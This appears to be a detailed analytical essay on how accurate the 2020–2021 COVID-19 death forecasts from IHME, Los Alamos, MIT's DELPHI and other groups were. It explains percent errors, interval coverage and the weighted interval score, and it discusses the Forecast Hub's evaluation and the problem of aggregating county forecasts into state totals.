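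The United States had about 65,000 reported deaths on 1 May and 71,000 on 5 May. Inquirer News' *US records 960 coronavirus deaths in 24 hours* (2020) gives the Johns Hopkins count for 30 May as 103,758, including 960 deaths that day. The CDC counted 103,700, so the choice of count makes no difference here. The total for 28 May was about 102,000, since the count had passed 100,000 by 27 May and was 102,798 at the end of 29 May.

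The table gives two scores for each forecast, one for the cumulative total and one for only the deaths after the tracker date. It also scores two simple rules. One assumes no further deaths, and the other assumes that deaths continue at their average daily pace since 25 April, when the total was 54,000.

| Forecast | Total forecast | Error on total | New deaths forecast | Error on new deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
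| **1 May, for 28 May** | | | | |
| Los Alamos | 108,000 | +6% | 43,000 | +16% |
| IHME (curve fit) | 72,000 | −29% | 7,000 | −81% |
| Same daily pace | 114,500 | +12% | 49,500 | +34% |
| No further deaths | 65,000 | −36% | 0 | −100% |
| **5 May, for 30 May** | | | | |
| MIT (DELPHI) | 111,000 | +7% | 40,000 | +22% |
| IHME (hybrid) | 110,000 | +6% | 39,000 | +19% |
| Los Alamos | 107,000 | +3% | 36,000 | +10% |
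| Same daily pace | 113,500 | +9% | 42,500 | +30% |
| No further deaths | 71,000 | −32% | 0 | −100% |

Every model looks about three times as accurate on the total as on new deaths, because the deaths already reported enlarge only the number that the miss is divided by:

$$\text{percent error on total}=\text{percent error on new deaths}\times\frac{\text{new deaths}}{\text{total deaths}}.$$

Of the 102,000 deaths by 28 May, 37,000 (36%) came after 1 May, so IHME's 81% error on those later deaths was a 29% error on the total. As an epidemic goes on, the deaths within any fixed forecast horizon become a smaller share of the total, so equally skilled forecasts look more accurate when scored on total deaths.

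IHME's 1 May forecast was only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no further deaths. It predicted 7,000 more deaths over four weeks, about three days' worth at the 1 May rate of 2,343 a day. IHME's earlier forecasts had also been too low. On 14 April it forecast 44,000 deaths by 25 April, when the count reached 54,000. A week later it forecast 66,000 by 16 May, a level the country passed on about 2 May.

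Between 1 May and 5 May, IHME's forecast of deaths by the end of the month rose by 38,000 because IHME changed its model. The country reported only 6,000 deaths in those four days, and the second target date was only two days later than the first, so neither explains the rise. IHME's last curve-fit forecast was 72,433 deaths by 4 August, as GeekWire reported, so its forecast of 72,000 by 28 May implied that deaths would have nearly stopped by then. The hybrid model of 4 May forecast 134,475 deaths by August.

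Reopening explains little of the rise. The Cato Institute commentary notes that the new projections still had deaths falling in states that had eased their rules. Los Alamos, which did not model individual distancing measures, was already forecasting 108,000 deaths by 28 May when IHME was still forecasting 72,000.

IHME's revisions could improve its national total without making its forecasts better everywhere. *Learning as We Go* (2020) treated the model as a black box and compared its daily forecasts for each state with the deaths reported there. It found that the point forecasts did not become more accurate from one update to the next.

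Errors in a cumulative forecast can also cancel. On 5 May MIT forecast 78,000 US deaths by 9 May and 111,000 by 30 May. The first figure was slightly low, as the toll passed 80,000 overnight on 9–10 May, according to *CDC Adds More COVID-19 Forecast Models* (2020), a post on the Avian Flu Diary blog. MIT therefore forecast 33,000 deaths for the three weeks in between, when the country reported about 24,000. That is nearly 40% too high, compared with 22% when the count starts on 5 May. IHME and Los Alamos each forecast 28,000 for the same three weeks, about a sixth too high.

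Policy changes do not easily explain why MIT's forecast was too high. According to the CDC page reposted on the blog, the forecast assumed that existing distancing measures would stay in place. Many states relaxed theirs in May, which should have raised deaths above the forecast if it had any effect by the target date.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the three groups. The two target dates are two days apart, so they provide little more than one outcome to score against, and the forecasts were changing quickly. Nicholas Reich of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who led the Forecast Hub, told NPR in mid-May that Los Alamos had gone from the most pessimistic model a few weeks earlier to one of the most optimistic, while IHME had moved the other way. The interview appears in LAist's *How To Make Sense of All The COVID-19 Projections?*.

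Reich's answer to such swings was the Hub's ensemble. With about 82,000 deaths reported by 12 May, the ensemble forecast a total of 110,000 by 6 June, and its member models' forecasts ranged from 103,000 to 120,000. The count reached about 110,000 on 5 June, so the ensemble was very close, while the highest model had forecast about a third too many new deaths and the lowest about a quarter too few. This was one good forecast, made when the models happened to fall on both sides of the outcome. Averaging could not have helped in mid-April, when nearly every model on the tracker was too low.

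### The international comparison

Evaluators need many forecasts for many places to draw general conclusions. Friedman and colleagues screened 386 models for their 2021 study. Seven had the dated archive and five-country coverage the team required, as well as downloadable forecasts of deaths at least four weeks ahead. The seven were IHME, DELPHI, Los Alamos and models from Imperial College London, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the University of Southern California (SIKJalpha) and the independent data scientist Youyang Gu.

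The rules leave a small and unusual sample. Most of the 386 groups did not keep a public record of their forecasts, so we can't tell whether they would have done better or worse. The five-country rule also excluded any group that forecast only the United States. Columbia University's model, for example, isn't among the seven, although Legal Planet lists its forecasts as 103,000 deaths by 28 May and 104,000 by 30 May, both within about 1% of the count.

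The team then shifted each forecast to match the reported death count on the day of release. The Los Alamos forecast in the 1 May list had 69,000 deaths for 2 May, when the reported count was 66,000. Matching it on that date would have lowered the whole forecast by 3,000, reducing the figure for 28 May from 108,000 to 105,000 and the error on the total from 6% to 3%. IHME's forecast, which had 62,000 deaths for 2 May, would have risen by 4,000, and its error would have fallen from 29% to about 25%. The adjustment is fair when two groups rely on different death counts, but it also removes any error a model already has on the day of release.

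The main results are median absolute percent errors on cumulative deaths at horizons of one to twelve weeks. The team calculated them in two ways. The "most current" results use the latest four weeks of releases that could be scored at each horizon, so the one-week errors come from forecasts made in January and February 2021, and the twelve-week errors from October and November 2020. This method uses the most recent evidence, but different horizons cover different stretches of the pandemic. The other method follows forecasts released in October 2020 for up to twelve weeks.

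For the October releases, the pooled error across models rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve. At six weeks every model's error was below 15%, with SIKJalpha at 6.9% and IHME at 9.4%. At twelve weeks SIKJalpha had an error of 23.7% and IHME 24.6%, while DELPHI had the highest at 36.4%. Los Alamos forecast only about six weeks ahead, so it has no twelve-week score. The "most current" method gives similar results, with errors of about 1% at one week and 8.0% at six. At twelve weeks its errors range from 23.6% for IHME to 37.6% for DELPHI.

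Part of the rise from 1.0% to 26.9% reflects the time of year being forecast. One-week forecasts made in October covered a period when deaths in many countries were still fairly steady, while twelve-week forecasts made that month reached into January, after a winter surge across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The longer forecasts therefore also covered a harder period to predict, and comparing only forecasts released in the same month does not separate the two effects.

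The study calls the six-week results "surprisingly good", but it compares the models only with one another and not with a simple rule, which gives little basis for that judgement. For example, a forecast of no further deaths would have been 33% too low in a country whose death total rose by half over the twelve weeks, a smaller miss than DELPHI's median error. In a country whose total doubled, it would have been 50% too low, and DELPHI's median error would look respectable by comparison.

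### Forecasts that ran low

In the October releases, the median errors at six weeks were −9.2% for DELPHI, −9.1% for Los Alamos and −10.2% for the UCLA model. The other models had little bias. Friedman and colleagues attribute the difference largely to winter. Models without a seasonal term tended to forecast flat or falling deaths, while seasonal models forecast large increases. IHME's model used the seasonal pattern of pneumonia.

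The designs of the two models fit this explanation. DELPHI's response curve always returned to low transmission once its temporary bump passed, and the Los Alamos method pulled case growth back toward last week's level after about two weeks. Both features produce low forecasts at the start of a long surge.

A 9% bias in total deaths can be a large error in new deaths. If a country had 1,000 cumulative deaths in mid-October and 1,250 six weeks later, a forecast 9.2% too low would give a total of 1,135. That implies 135 new deaths when 250 occurred, which is 46% too few.

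Accuracy also varied by region, and the regions that were hardest to forecast changed over the year. For forecasts released in July, the six-week error was 24.7% in sub-Saharan Africa and 21.6% in Latin America and the Caribbean. For October, it was 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and 11.4% in high-income countries. Errors were largest wherever an epidemic was about to change direction, so a region's low error in one season was weak evidence about the next. The regional and global figures use country-level results, in which the United States counts as one country among many, so they can't be used to determine which model was best for an American state.

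### Closer to the first wave

The October results describe models that had been revised for months. Two earlier drafts of the same study, which the team posted in 2020, give better evidence for the spring and treat IHME's three model versions separately. The first draft pools all the models and gives the errors of four-week-ahead forecasts by month of release.

| Month of release | Error on cumulative deaths | Error on weekly deaths |
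|---|---|---|
| March | 94.9% | not given |
| April | 25.1% | 65.1% |
| May | 13.6% | 62.5% |
| June | 10.2% | 67.0% |

The models' forecasts of cumulative deaths seem to have improved greatly, but their forecasts of weekly deaths did not improve between April and June. The draft concludes that only the running total became easier to forecast.

The earlier formula explains the difference. Suppose a forecast is 65% off on new deaths in both April and June. If the total doubles over four weeks in April, new deaths are half of it and the error on the total is about 33%. If the total grows by 15% in June, new deaths are 13% of it and the error is about 8.5%. The published error falls by about three-quarters, even though the forecasts of new deaths are no more accurate.

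The March figure is for IHME's curve-fit model, the only one of the group available that month. A median error of 94.9% at four weeks, even on cumulative deaths, is very poor, though many states then had few deaths, which inflates percentage errors.

The next table compares the three groups' forecasts of cumulative deaths. The spring and summer rows come from the drafts, and the October rows come from the published study.

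| Released | Weeks ahead | IHME | Los Alamos | DELPHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 6 | not among the best three (curve fit) | 26.5% | 29.3% |
| May | 6 | 11.6% (hybrid) | 14.0% | not among the best three |
| June | 4 | 6.4% (spline) | 8.0% | not among the best three |
| June | 6 | 13.4% (spline) | 12.6% | 17.7% |
| October | 6 | 9.4% (spline) | under 15% | under 15% |
| October | 12 | 24.6% (spline) | no forecast | 36.4% |

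In April Los Alamos had the lowest error of any model, just ahead of Gu's at 26.7%. IHME's hybrid model led in May. In June, whether IHME or Los Alamos did better depended on the forecast horizon, and the gaps were small. The two June rows also cover different forecasts, because the first draft dates from July, when only releases from about the first half of June were four weeks old.

I would treat these gaps of one or two points as ties, because each model's median error is taken over the places it covered, and in the spring the groups did not cover the same places. In April, IHME was already forecasting for Europe, while Los Alamos had started with US states. A group's median error can rise when it adds countries with small, erratic epidemics, even if its model is no worse.

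The bias seen in the autumn forecasts was already present in June. At six weeks, DELPHI's June forecasts had a median error of −6.0% and those of Los Alamos −6.9%, against −0.3% for IHME. Imperial College's April forecasts were far too high, with a median error of +2,164.8% at six weeks. Friedman and colleagues say models that simulate transmission easily overshoot this way because infections can double quickly in the equations, while real people and governments react to rising deaths.

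### IHME staff as judges

Members of IHME's COVID-19 forecasting team, including the institute's director, Christopher Murray, co-wrote the study, which found IHME's model to be one of the two best at twelve weeks. Researchers who evaluate their own model can influence the result without altering any data, by choosing which models qualify, which month to feature and which measure to put first. Several of these choices suited IHME. The five-country rule favors groups that aim to forecast globally, the October forecasts extended into winter, which IHME's model had a term for, and the headline measure was cumulative deaths, on which every model looks good.

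Some of these criticisms have fair answers. The team chose October because it was recent but old enough to have twelve-week outcomes, and the drafts had featured June for the same reason. The results also don't always favor IHME. SIKJalpha beat it at both six and twelve weeks, and the first draft didn't place IHME's curve-fit model among the best three for April. The team also published its code, the collected forecasts and the death counts, so a skeptic can rerun the comparison on weekly deaths or on another month. Open code lets others catch a mistake or a slanted choice, but somebody has to do the work, and it can't restore the models that the entry rules excluded.

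Outside scoring partly agrees with the study. *Learning as We Go*, like the drafts, judged IHME's early forecasts poor. Colonna and Evans (2020), in *Assessing the Performance of COVID-19 Forecasting Models in the U.S.*, tested nine commonly used models from the Forecast Hub's archive on deaths in four states over eight weeks of summer 2020. They averaged the ratio of observed to predicted deaths on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting half the true number counts the same as forecasting double. This removes the advantage that percent errors give to low forecasts.

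Nearly all of the nine models forecast too few deaths, some by a wide margin. Only two had both an average bias under 10% and a geometric standard deviation under 1.6. At 1.6, a forecast of 100 deaths would be followed by between about 63 and 160 deaths roughly two times in three. The low forecasts match the June and October bias that Friedman's team found in DELPHI and Los Alamos. They do not confirm IHME's ranking, because Colonna and Evans give their main results for the nine models as a group. The Forecast Hub's own evaluation is a better test of the ranking, and it scores the stated ranges as well as the central forecasts.

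## Scoring the stated uncertainty

The errors compared so far are in the central forecasts. The groups also published ranges, and Murray advised hospital planners to prepare for the upper end of IHME's. If a range is too narrow, a state's reported deaths will often exceed the upper end, and if it is very wide, a planner who follows the upper end will set aside far more beds than patients need.

### Coverage

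*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a group publishes a 95% interval for each of 50 states and 40 states then report a figure inside theirs, coverage is 80%. The other 20% of outcomes fell outside the intervals, four times the 5% the group predicted.

Evaluators have to check the width of the ranges as well as their coverage, because a forecaster can raise coverage by making the ranges wider. A reader made this point in April 2020 in a comment on *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts*, a post about IHME's forecasts on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The reader imagined a forecaster who gives 48 states a range from zero to infinity and the other two a figure sure to be wrong. These useless forecasts would have 96% coverage.

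### IHME's next-day ranges

Gelman's post was about an early draft of *Learning as We Go*, by Roman Marchant, Sally Cripps and three other researchers. They compared IHME's 95% ranges for daily deaths in each state and Washington, DC, with the Johns Hopkins counts. The table shows their results for the dates for which IHME published one-day-ahead forecasts.

| Date | IHME version | Count inside range | Count below range | Count above range |
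|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | First curve fit | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | First curve fit | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | First curve fit | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | First curve fit | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | Revised curve fit | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 8 April | Revised curve fit | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| 13 April | Revised curve fit | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | Revised curve fit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
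| 28 April | Revised curve fit | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 29 April | Revised curve fit | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | Hybrid | 45% | 47% | 8% |

On each of the first four days, between 51% and 76% of locations reported a number of deaths outside IHME's range, which should have contained 95% of the reported numbers. (The paper's discussion gives 49% to 73%, but the daily figures support the higher numbers.) The ranges were too high in nearly half the locations on 30 March, then too low in about half on 31 March.

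A range for the next day's reported deaths has to allow for erratic reporting. One of Gelman's readers, who had downloaded IHME's files, found ranges as narrow as 129 to 131 and even 29 to 29. If deaths occurred independently at an average of 29 a day, chance alone would spread the daily count from about 19 to 40. Some readers defended IHME. One argued that the fault lay in the data, because the counts swung from day to day while the forecasts stayed smooth. Another, from Montana, noted that the state had four deaths when IHME's upper limit was probably two or three, a miss that would change nobody's plans. Both points are reasonable defences of the central forecasts, but they don't justify such narrow ranges.

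Newer data didn't help the first version much either. IHME's ranges for 1 April contained 43% of the counts when made three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead. For 31 March, Marchant's team looked at the 25 locations where deaths exceeded the next-day range. The errors there were almost the same as in the forecasts made a day earlier, so the extra day of data had barely changed the forecast.

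Coverage improved in April, when IHME began to set its ranges from the errors of past forecasts. With 51 locations, coverage below 88% is too low to be explained by chance, so the ranges were still too narrow on 4, 8 and 13 April and acceptable after that. This calculation treats the states as independent, though a weekend can lower the count in many of them at once. To measure width, the team divided each state's range on the day of its forecast peak by the forecast for that day. This ratio rose sharply in April, while the central forecasts got no better and were somewhat worse on 4 and 13 April, so coverage improved because the ranges widened.

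The wider ranges were still an improvement, since a group that can't forecast a state's deaths closely should publish a wide range. But Marchant's team doubted that ranges so wide could guide decisions about supplies and staffing. The ranges narrowed again with the hybrid model, and coverage fell to 45%. Its three-day-ahead ranges for 4 May contained only 23% of the counts, and in 71% of locations reported deaths fell below the range.

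### New York, March to June 2020

All five members of Marchant's team also worked on the New York study by Chin and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent checks on IHME. The New York study covers forecasts of daily deaths in the state between 25 March and 5 June 2020. It compares IHME and Los Alamos with Youyang Gu's model and one from the University of Texas at Austin, but does not include DELPHI.

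Across all four models and all horizons, only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the count that the model had trained on. Because deaths vary by chance, even a perfect forecaster would miss that range sometimes. If a state can expect 100 deaths on a given day, the count will fall within ten of that number about 70% of the time. None of the models was clearly the most accurate throughout, whether Chin and colleagues used the average percent error or the largest.

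The models missed with their ranges as follows.

| Model | Forecasts | Counts outside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, first curve fit | 24–31 March, 1 to 14 days ahead | 45.7% |
| IHME, revised curve fit | 3 April–3 May | 26.0% |
| IHME, hybrid and later | From 4 May | 47.4% |
| Los Alamos | From 16 April, 1 day ahead | 40.0% |
| Los Alamos | From 16 April, 14 days ahead | 9.1% |
| Texas | From 14 April, 1 day ahead | 14.6% |
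| Texas | From 14 April, 14 days ahead | 67.5% |
| Gu | From 2 April, all horizons | 31.1% |

In New York, as in the national study, IHME's ranges were wider in April and narrower after the May revision. The April ranges were on the order of 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, and the counts still fell outside them a quarter of the time. Marchant's team described IHME's first forecasts for New York as consistently accurate, but Chin and colleagues found that nearly half the counts fell outside the ranges. Marchant's national study used Johns Hopkins counts and looked at most four days ahead, while Chin's New York study used the *Times* series and looked up to 14 days ahead. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

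Los Alamos had the best coverage from five days ahead onward, and Chin and colleagues concluded that it was the only model to approach 95%. But the evidence is thin, because Los Alamos published only twice a week. It issued about 15 forecasts between 16 April and 5 June, and about 11 of those reached two weeks ahead before the study ended. The percentages match six misses in 15 and one miss in 11. If a model's ranges covered only 75% of outcomes and its misses were independent, it would still have one miss or none in 11 about a fifth of the time. The forecasts also began at the peak, so Los Alamos's ranges were not tested while deaths were climbing.

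Its six misses in 15 at one day ahead are harder to attribute to a small sample, because that is far too many for a 95% range. The short-range forecasts tended to be too high. The later COFFEE equations would probably also give ranges that are too narrow for the next few days. The Texas model's ranges, by contrast, were fairly good for the next day, but two weeks ahead they missed two-thirds of the time, mostly because the state reported more deaths than the model allowed for.

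The study also checked IHME's forecasts of intensive care bed use in New York, which were why hospitals wanted the model. Every range IHME published from 25 to 31 March for bed use on 1 April missed the true figure, though the ranges were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. The forecasts were much too high then, but too low from the third week of April. In late April, IHME forecast that New York would need no intensive care beds for COVID-19 by mid-May.

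In their commentary on the New York study, *Individual model forecasts can be misleading, but together they are useful*, Buckee and Johansson (2020) argued that the models' failures were a reason to combine them. To compare a combination with single models, evaluators needed a score that rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated ranges.

### The weighted interval score

The usual choice is the *weighted interval score*, or WIS. It starts from a score for a single range. Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of the range and *y* the reported figure. Let α be the share of outcomes that the range is supposed to miss, so α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the interval score as

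$$IS_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A wider range raises the score, and an outcome outside the range adds a penalty proportional to its distance from the range. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a group's 50% interval for deaths is 40 to 60, and the state reports 30. The interval's width is 20. The outcome is 10 below the interval, and 2/α is 4, so the penalty is 4 times 10, or 40. Adding the width and the penalty gives an interval score of 60. Cramer and colleagues use the same interval and outcome as their example but label the 40 a penalty for underprediction. The forecast was too high, so the penalty is for overprediction.

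Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their uncertainty honestly. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. Raising the upper end by one death always adds one point to the score, but it also removes 40 points whenever the outcome is above the new upper end. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than one in 40, or 2.5%. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score will stop at the point that leaves a 2.5% chance above it, which is where the upper end of a 95% interval belongs. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

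The WIS combines the scores of *K* intervals with the error of the median, *m*:

$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With only the 50% interval, *K* is 1 and the example works out as

$$WIS=\frac{0.5\times 20+0.25\times 60}{1.5}\approx 16.7.$$

The result is in deaths. If the group had given only a point forecast of 50, its WIS would have been 20, the same as its absolute error. Including a 50% interval lowered the score to 16.7. The next table shows what other 50% intervals around the same median would have scored for outcomes of 30 and 50.

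| 50% interval | WIS if 30 die | WIS if 50 die |
|---|---|---|
| None (point forecast) | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 48 to 52 | 19.3 | 0.7 |
| 40 to 60 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 to 70 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

The widest range scores worst when the outcome is low, even though it contains that outcome, and a range from zero to infinity would have an infinite score. A narrow range scores well only if its median is close to the outcome.

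The Forecast Hub's format has 11 intervals, so *K* is 11 in its evaluations. Wide intervals add little to the full score. Each extra death of width adds 0.25 to the sum for a 50% interval but only 0.025 for a 95% interval. If the observed number of deaths falls outside an interval, each death between that number and the nearest end of the interval adds 1.

### Relative WIS

Average WIS is not a fair way to compare models that forecast different weeks or places. Suppose one group forecasts only in summer and averages 16, while a baseline that repeats last week's deaths averages 20. Another group forecasts only in winter and averages 45, while the baseline averages 60. The summer group has the lower (better) average, but the winter group beat the baseline by more, 25% against 20%. Comparing each group with the baseline can also mislead. If every other model averaged 36 that winter, the baseline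 was unusually easy to beat, and the winter group did worse than all the other models.

Bracher (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*, proposed a method that uses all of these comparisons. For every pair of models *i* and *j*, the evaluator takes the forecasts that both made and divides the mean WIS of *i* by that of *j*. The skill of model *i* is the geometric mean of its ratios against all *M* models:

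$$\theta_i=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\right)^{1/M},\qquad \text{relative WIS}_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

If every model made every forecast, a model's relative weighted interval score (WIS) would equal its mean WIS divided by the baseline's. The method assumes that a group doesn't skip weeks because it expects to do badly in them.

Bracher used the weighted interval score (WIS) to compare state-level forecasts that 12 models made between 18 May and 24 August 2020. DELPHI was not among them. Los Alamos had a skill of 0.89, IHME 0.92 and the baseline 1.09, where lower is better. Dividing by the baseline's skill gives a relative WIS of 0.82 for Los Alamos and 0.84 for IHME. Compared directly with the baseline, each had a mean WIS 19% lower.

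Bracher also tested whether such gaps could be due to chance. The test randomly swaps the two models' scores on each forecast date and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. For every pair among the four models ranked just ahead of the baseline, which included IHME and Los Alamos, this happened in a quarter or more of the shuffles. Fifteen weeks of forecasts for most of the states weren't enough to distinguish IHME's performance from Los Alamos's.

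Relative WIS depends on the baseline, so scores from studies with different baselines aren't directly comparable. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS "the de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting, but it uses ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series, as its baseline. A score of 0.8 against ARIMA doesn't mean the same as 0.8 against a rule that repeats last week's deaths.

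### The Forecast Hub's evaluation

Cramer and colleagues ran the largest test of the three groups' forecasts. They scored forecasts of weekly deaths for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. A model qualified if it had a complete forecast, with all 23 quantiles and at least 25 locations, in at least 47 of those weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, including the Hub's baseline and its ensemble.

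Besides the relative WIS, the table gives the relative mean absolute error, which compares the central forecasts with the baseline's in the same way.

| Model | Forecasts scored | Relative WIS | Relative mean absolute error | 95% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHME (SEIR) | 11,116 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 59% | 25% |
| Los Alamos | 13,560 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 83% | 38% |
| DELPHI | 11,064 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 82% | 46% |
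| Baseline | 15,460 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |

On this measure, IHME had about 21% less error than the baseline, Los Alamos about 15% less, and the Hub's ensemble about 39% less. People from IHME, MIT and Los Alamos helped write the paper, as did people behind most of the models scored. But the Hub had fixed its rules before the deaths occurred, which left much less room to favor anyone than in the international comparison by IHME's staff.

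On weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, DELPHI was no more accurate on average than a baseline that repeats last week's figure, a comparison missing from the MIT team's own test. The baseline is hard to beat over short periods. Only 11 models had a lower average WIS one week ahead, but 19 did four weeks ahead. DELPHI's stated uncertainty was better than its central forecasts. Its 50% intervals contained 46% of outcomes, close to the target, and seven other models came as close.

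All three groups were overconfident in their 95% ranges, as were most of the 28 models. Outcomes fell outside the ranges 17% of the time for Los Alamos, 18% for DELPHI and 41% for IHME.

### Why IHME scored well with poor coverage

Coverage measures only whether the outcome fell outside the range, while the WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. Suppose 100 people died in a state in one week, and two groups had made these forecasts.

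| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 108 | 130 |
| 50% interval | 105 to 111 | 110 to 150 |
| 95% interval | 102 to 114 | 80 to 190 |
| 100 inside the 95% interval? | No | Yes |
| WIS | 5.1 | 15.1 |

Both of Group A's intervals missed, but its WIS is a third of Group B's because all its numbers were close to 100. If A kept making forecasts like this, it would have terrible coverage but an excellent WIS. A wider 95% interval, from 95 to 121, would still have improved its WIS to 4.5.

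IHME's record in the Hub shows the same pattern in a milder form. Its lead over Los Alamos came mostly from its central forecasts, which were 18% better than the baseline's, compared with 9% for Los Alamos. Los Alamos gained more from its stated ranges, since its relative WIS is six points lower than its relative absolute error, while IHME's is three points lower.

A model with good central forecasts can lose its advantage over the baseline if its ranges are too narrow. Covid19Sim, another model in the evaluation, had central forecasts 15% better than the baseline's, but its 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes, and its relative WIS was 1.02. The 95% intervals of the DDS-NBDS model contained 86% of outcomes, more than those of any of the three groups, but its relative WIS was 1.25 because its central forecasts were often far off.

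The WIS also penalizes overconfident forecasts fairly lightly. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Bracher and colleagues compared the two on forecasts from a CDC flu contest. Two models with accurate central forecasts but much too narrow ranges did fairly well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. IHME's forecasts had a similar fault, so a logarithmic score would probably have penalized them more heavily. The Hub couldn't use one, because a set of quantiles doesn't show how much probability lies far outside the widest interval.

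Bracher and colleagues defend the more lenient weighted interval score (WIS) with an example. One forecaster expects about 60 hospital patients, another expects about 80 with a tighter range, and 190 arrive. The logarithmic score favors the first forecaster, whose wider distribution gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The WIS, where lower is better, favors the second, with 88.9 against 105.3 according to figures later supplied in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). The second forecast was arguably more useful, since a hospital preparing for its 95th percentile would have had 128 beds instead of 118.

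On average, IHME was a better choice than Los Alamos or DELPHI for an official who wanted a single forecast of a state's deaths in the next month, but a worse one for an official who needed a safe upper limit. If half of IHME's misses were above its range, deaths exceeded the upper end about one time in five, though IHME had put the chance at one in 40. The true rate may be higher, because the models in general lost more points for forecasting too low than too high.

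### Which IHME model earned the score

The Hub's result provides almost no evidence about the forecasts that IHME published in March 2020, because the evaluation begins in the week of 19 April. *Potential trajectories of COVID-19* (Murray, 2020) dates the end of the curve-fit model to 3 May, so that model can account for only about the first two of the 79 weeks. The score of 0.79 belongs to the SEIR-based versions that followed, and it covers only forecasts up to four weeks ahead, whereas in March IHME was forecasting four months ahead.

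Bracher's list uses the archive's label "IHME-CurveFit", although the forecasts date from 18 May onward, after IHME had moved to its hybrid model. A reader who saw that label beside a good score could easily credit the bell curve by mistake.

The best evidence on the early model's ranges is still the work of Marchant's team and of Chin and colleagues. The later model's ranges were still too narrow, but its 41% miss rate can't be compared directly with their figures, because it is based on weekly totals, which smooth out the daily reporting swings that caused some of the March misses.

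### Later scores from the archive

Other researchers have since used the Hub's archive, mostly to test new models against old ones. *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information* (2022) compares several teams' forecasts of weekly US deaths from July 2020 to October 2021, using the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Los Alamos had an error of about 1,600 deaths one week ahead and 4,200 four weeks ahead. Averaged over the four horizons, it came fifth, behind the Hub's ensemble, two simulation or statistical models and the paper's own new model. The paper scores only central forecasts, not ranges, but its results agree with Cramer and colleagues' finding that Los Alamos was a respectable model but not among the best. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* applies coverage and WIS to the Hub's forecasts of cases,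 which are probably harder to predict than deaths.

The WIS measures error in numbers of deaths, so large states and bad weeks dominate the averages. Bracher and colleagues consider this appropriate, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting two when four occur. Bosse (2024) points out that epidemics grow multiplicatively, and proposes taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Both mistakes then count about the same, as they would if error were measured in percent. On data from the European counterpart of the Forecast Hub, this changed the ranking of the forecasters.

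A log scale might also change the order of the three American groups, because it would give small states much more weight, and Murray had acknowledged that IHME's hybrid model struggled with small epidemics. IHME's six-point lead over Los Alamos could shrink or disappear. Its poor coverage would stay the same, since taking logarithms doesn't move an outcome into or out of a forecast's range.

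## State forecasts and county forecasts

By 1 May 2020, more than 70% of US counties had reported two or fewer COVID-19 deaths. A county forecast that misses by two deaths can therefore be poor, while a state forecast that misses by 50 can be very good. Evaluators published both county and state errors that year, and these can't be compared unless they cover the same places.

### Errors that cancel

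Suppose a state has two counties. A group forecasts 30 deaths next week in one and 10 in the other, and each county then reports 20. Both county forecasts are off by 10 deaths, or 50%. The state forecast is 40, which matches the reported total.

The same thing happens, less neatly, whenever a forecaster adds counties together. If *F* is the forecast for a county and *A* the reported figure, then

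$$\Big|\sum_{\text{counties}}(F-A)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_{\text{counties}}|F-A|.$$

When county forecasts are added up, the absolute error of the state total is never larger than the sum of the absolute county errors, and it is smaller whenever one county's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. If one group forecasts states, another forecasts counties, and an evaluator scores each on its own scale, the state group has an advantage in percentage error that has nothing to do with its model. A fair comparison adds up the county forecasts and scores both groups on states. The evaluator can't score both groups on counties, because a state forecast has no county breakdown.

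Adding up county forecasts doesn't remove every error. If a group assumes that a lockdown will hold and the governor lifts it, its forecasts will probably be too low in most counties, and so will its total for the state. A state score therefore mostly measures the errors that counties share and doesn't reveal local ones. A supplier who followed the forecast of 30 deaths in one county and 10 in the other would have sent three-quarters of the state's ventilators to a county that needed half of them.

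### How much is chance

Deaths vary by chance, so even a forecaster who knew the true risk of death in every county would make errors. If deaths occur independently and the expected number is λ, the standard deviation of the count is √λ, or 1/√λ of the expected number.

| Expected deaths | Standard deviation | As a share of expected deaths | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 3% | 0% |
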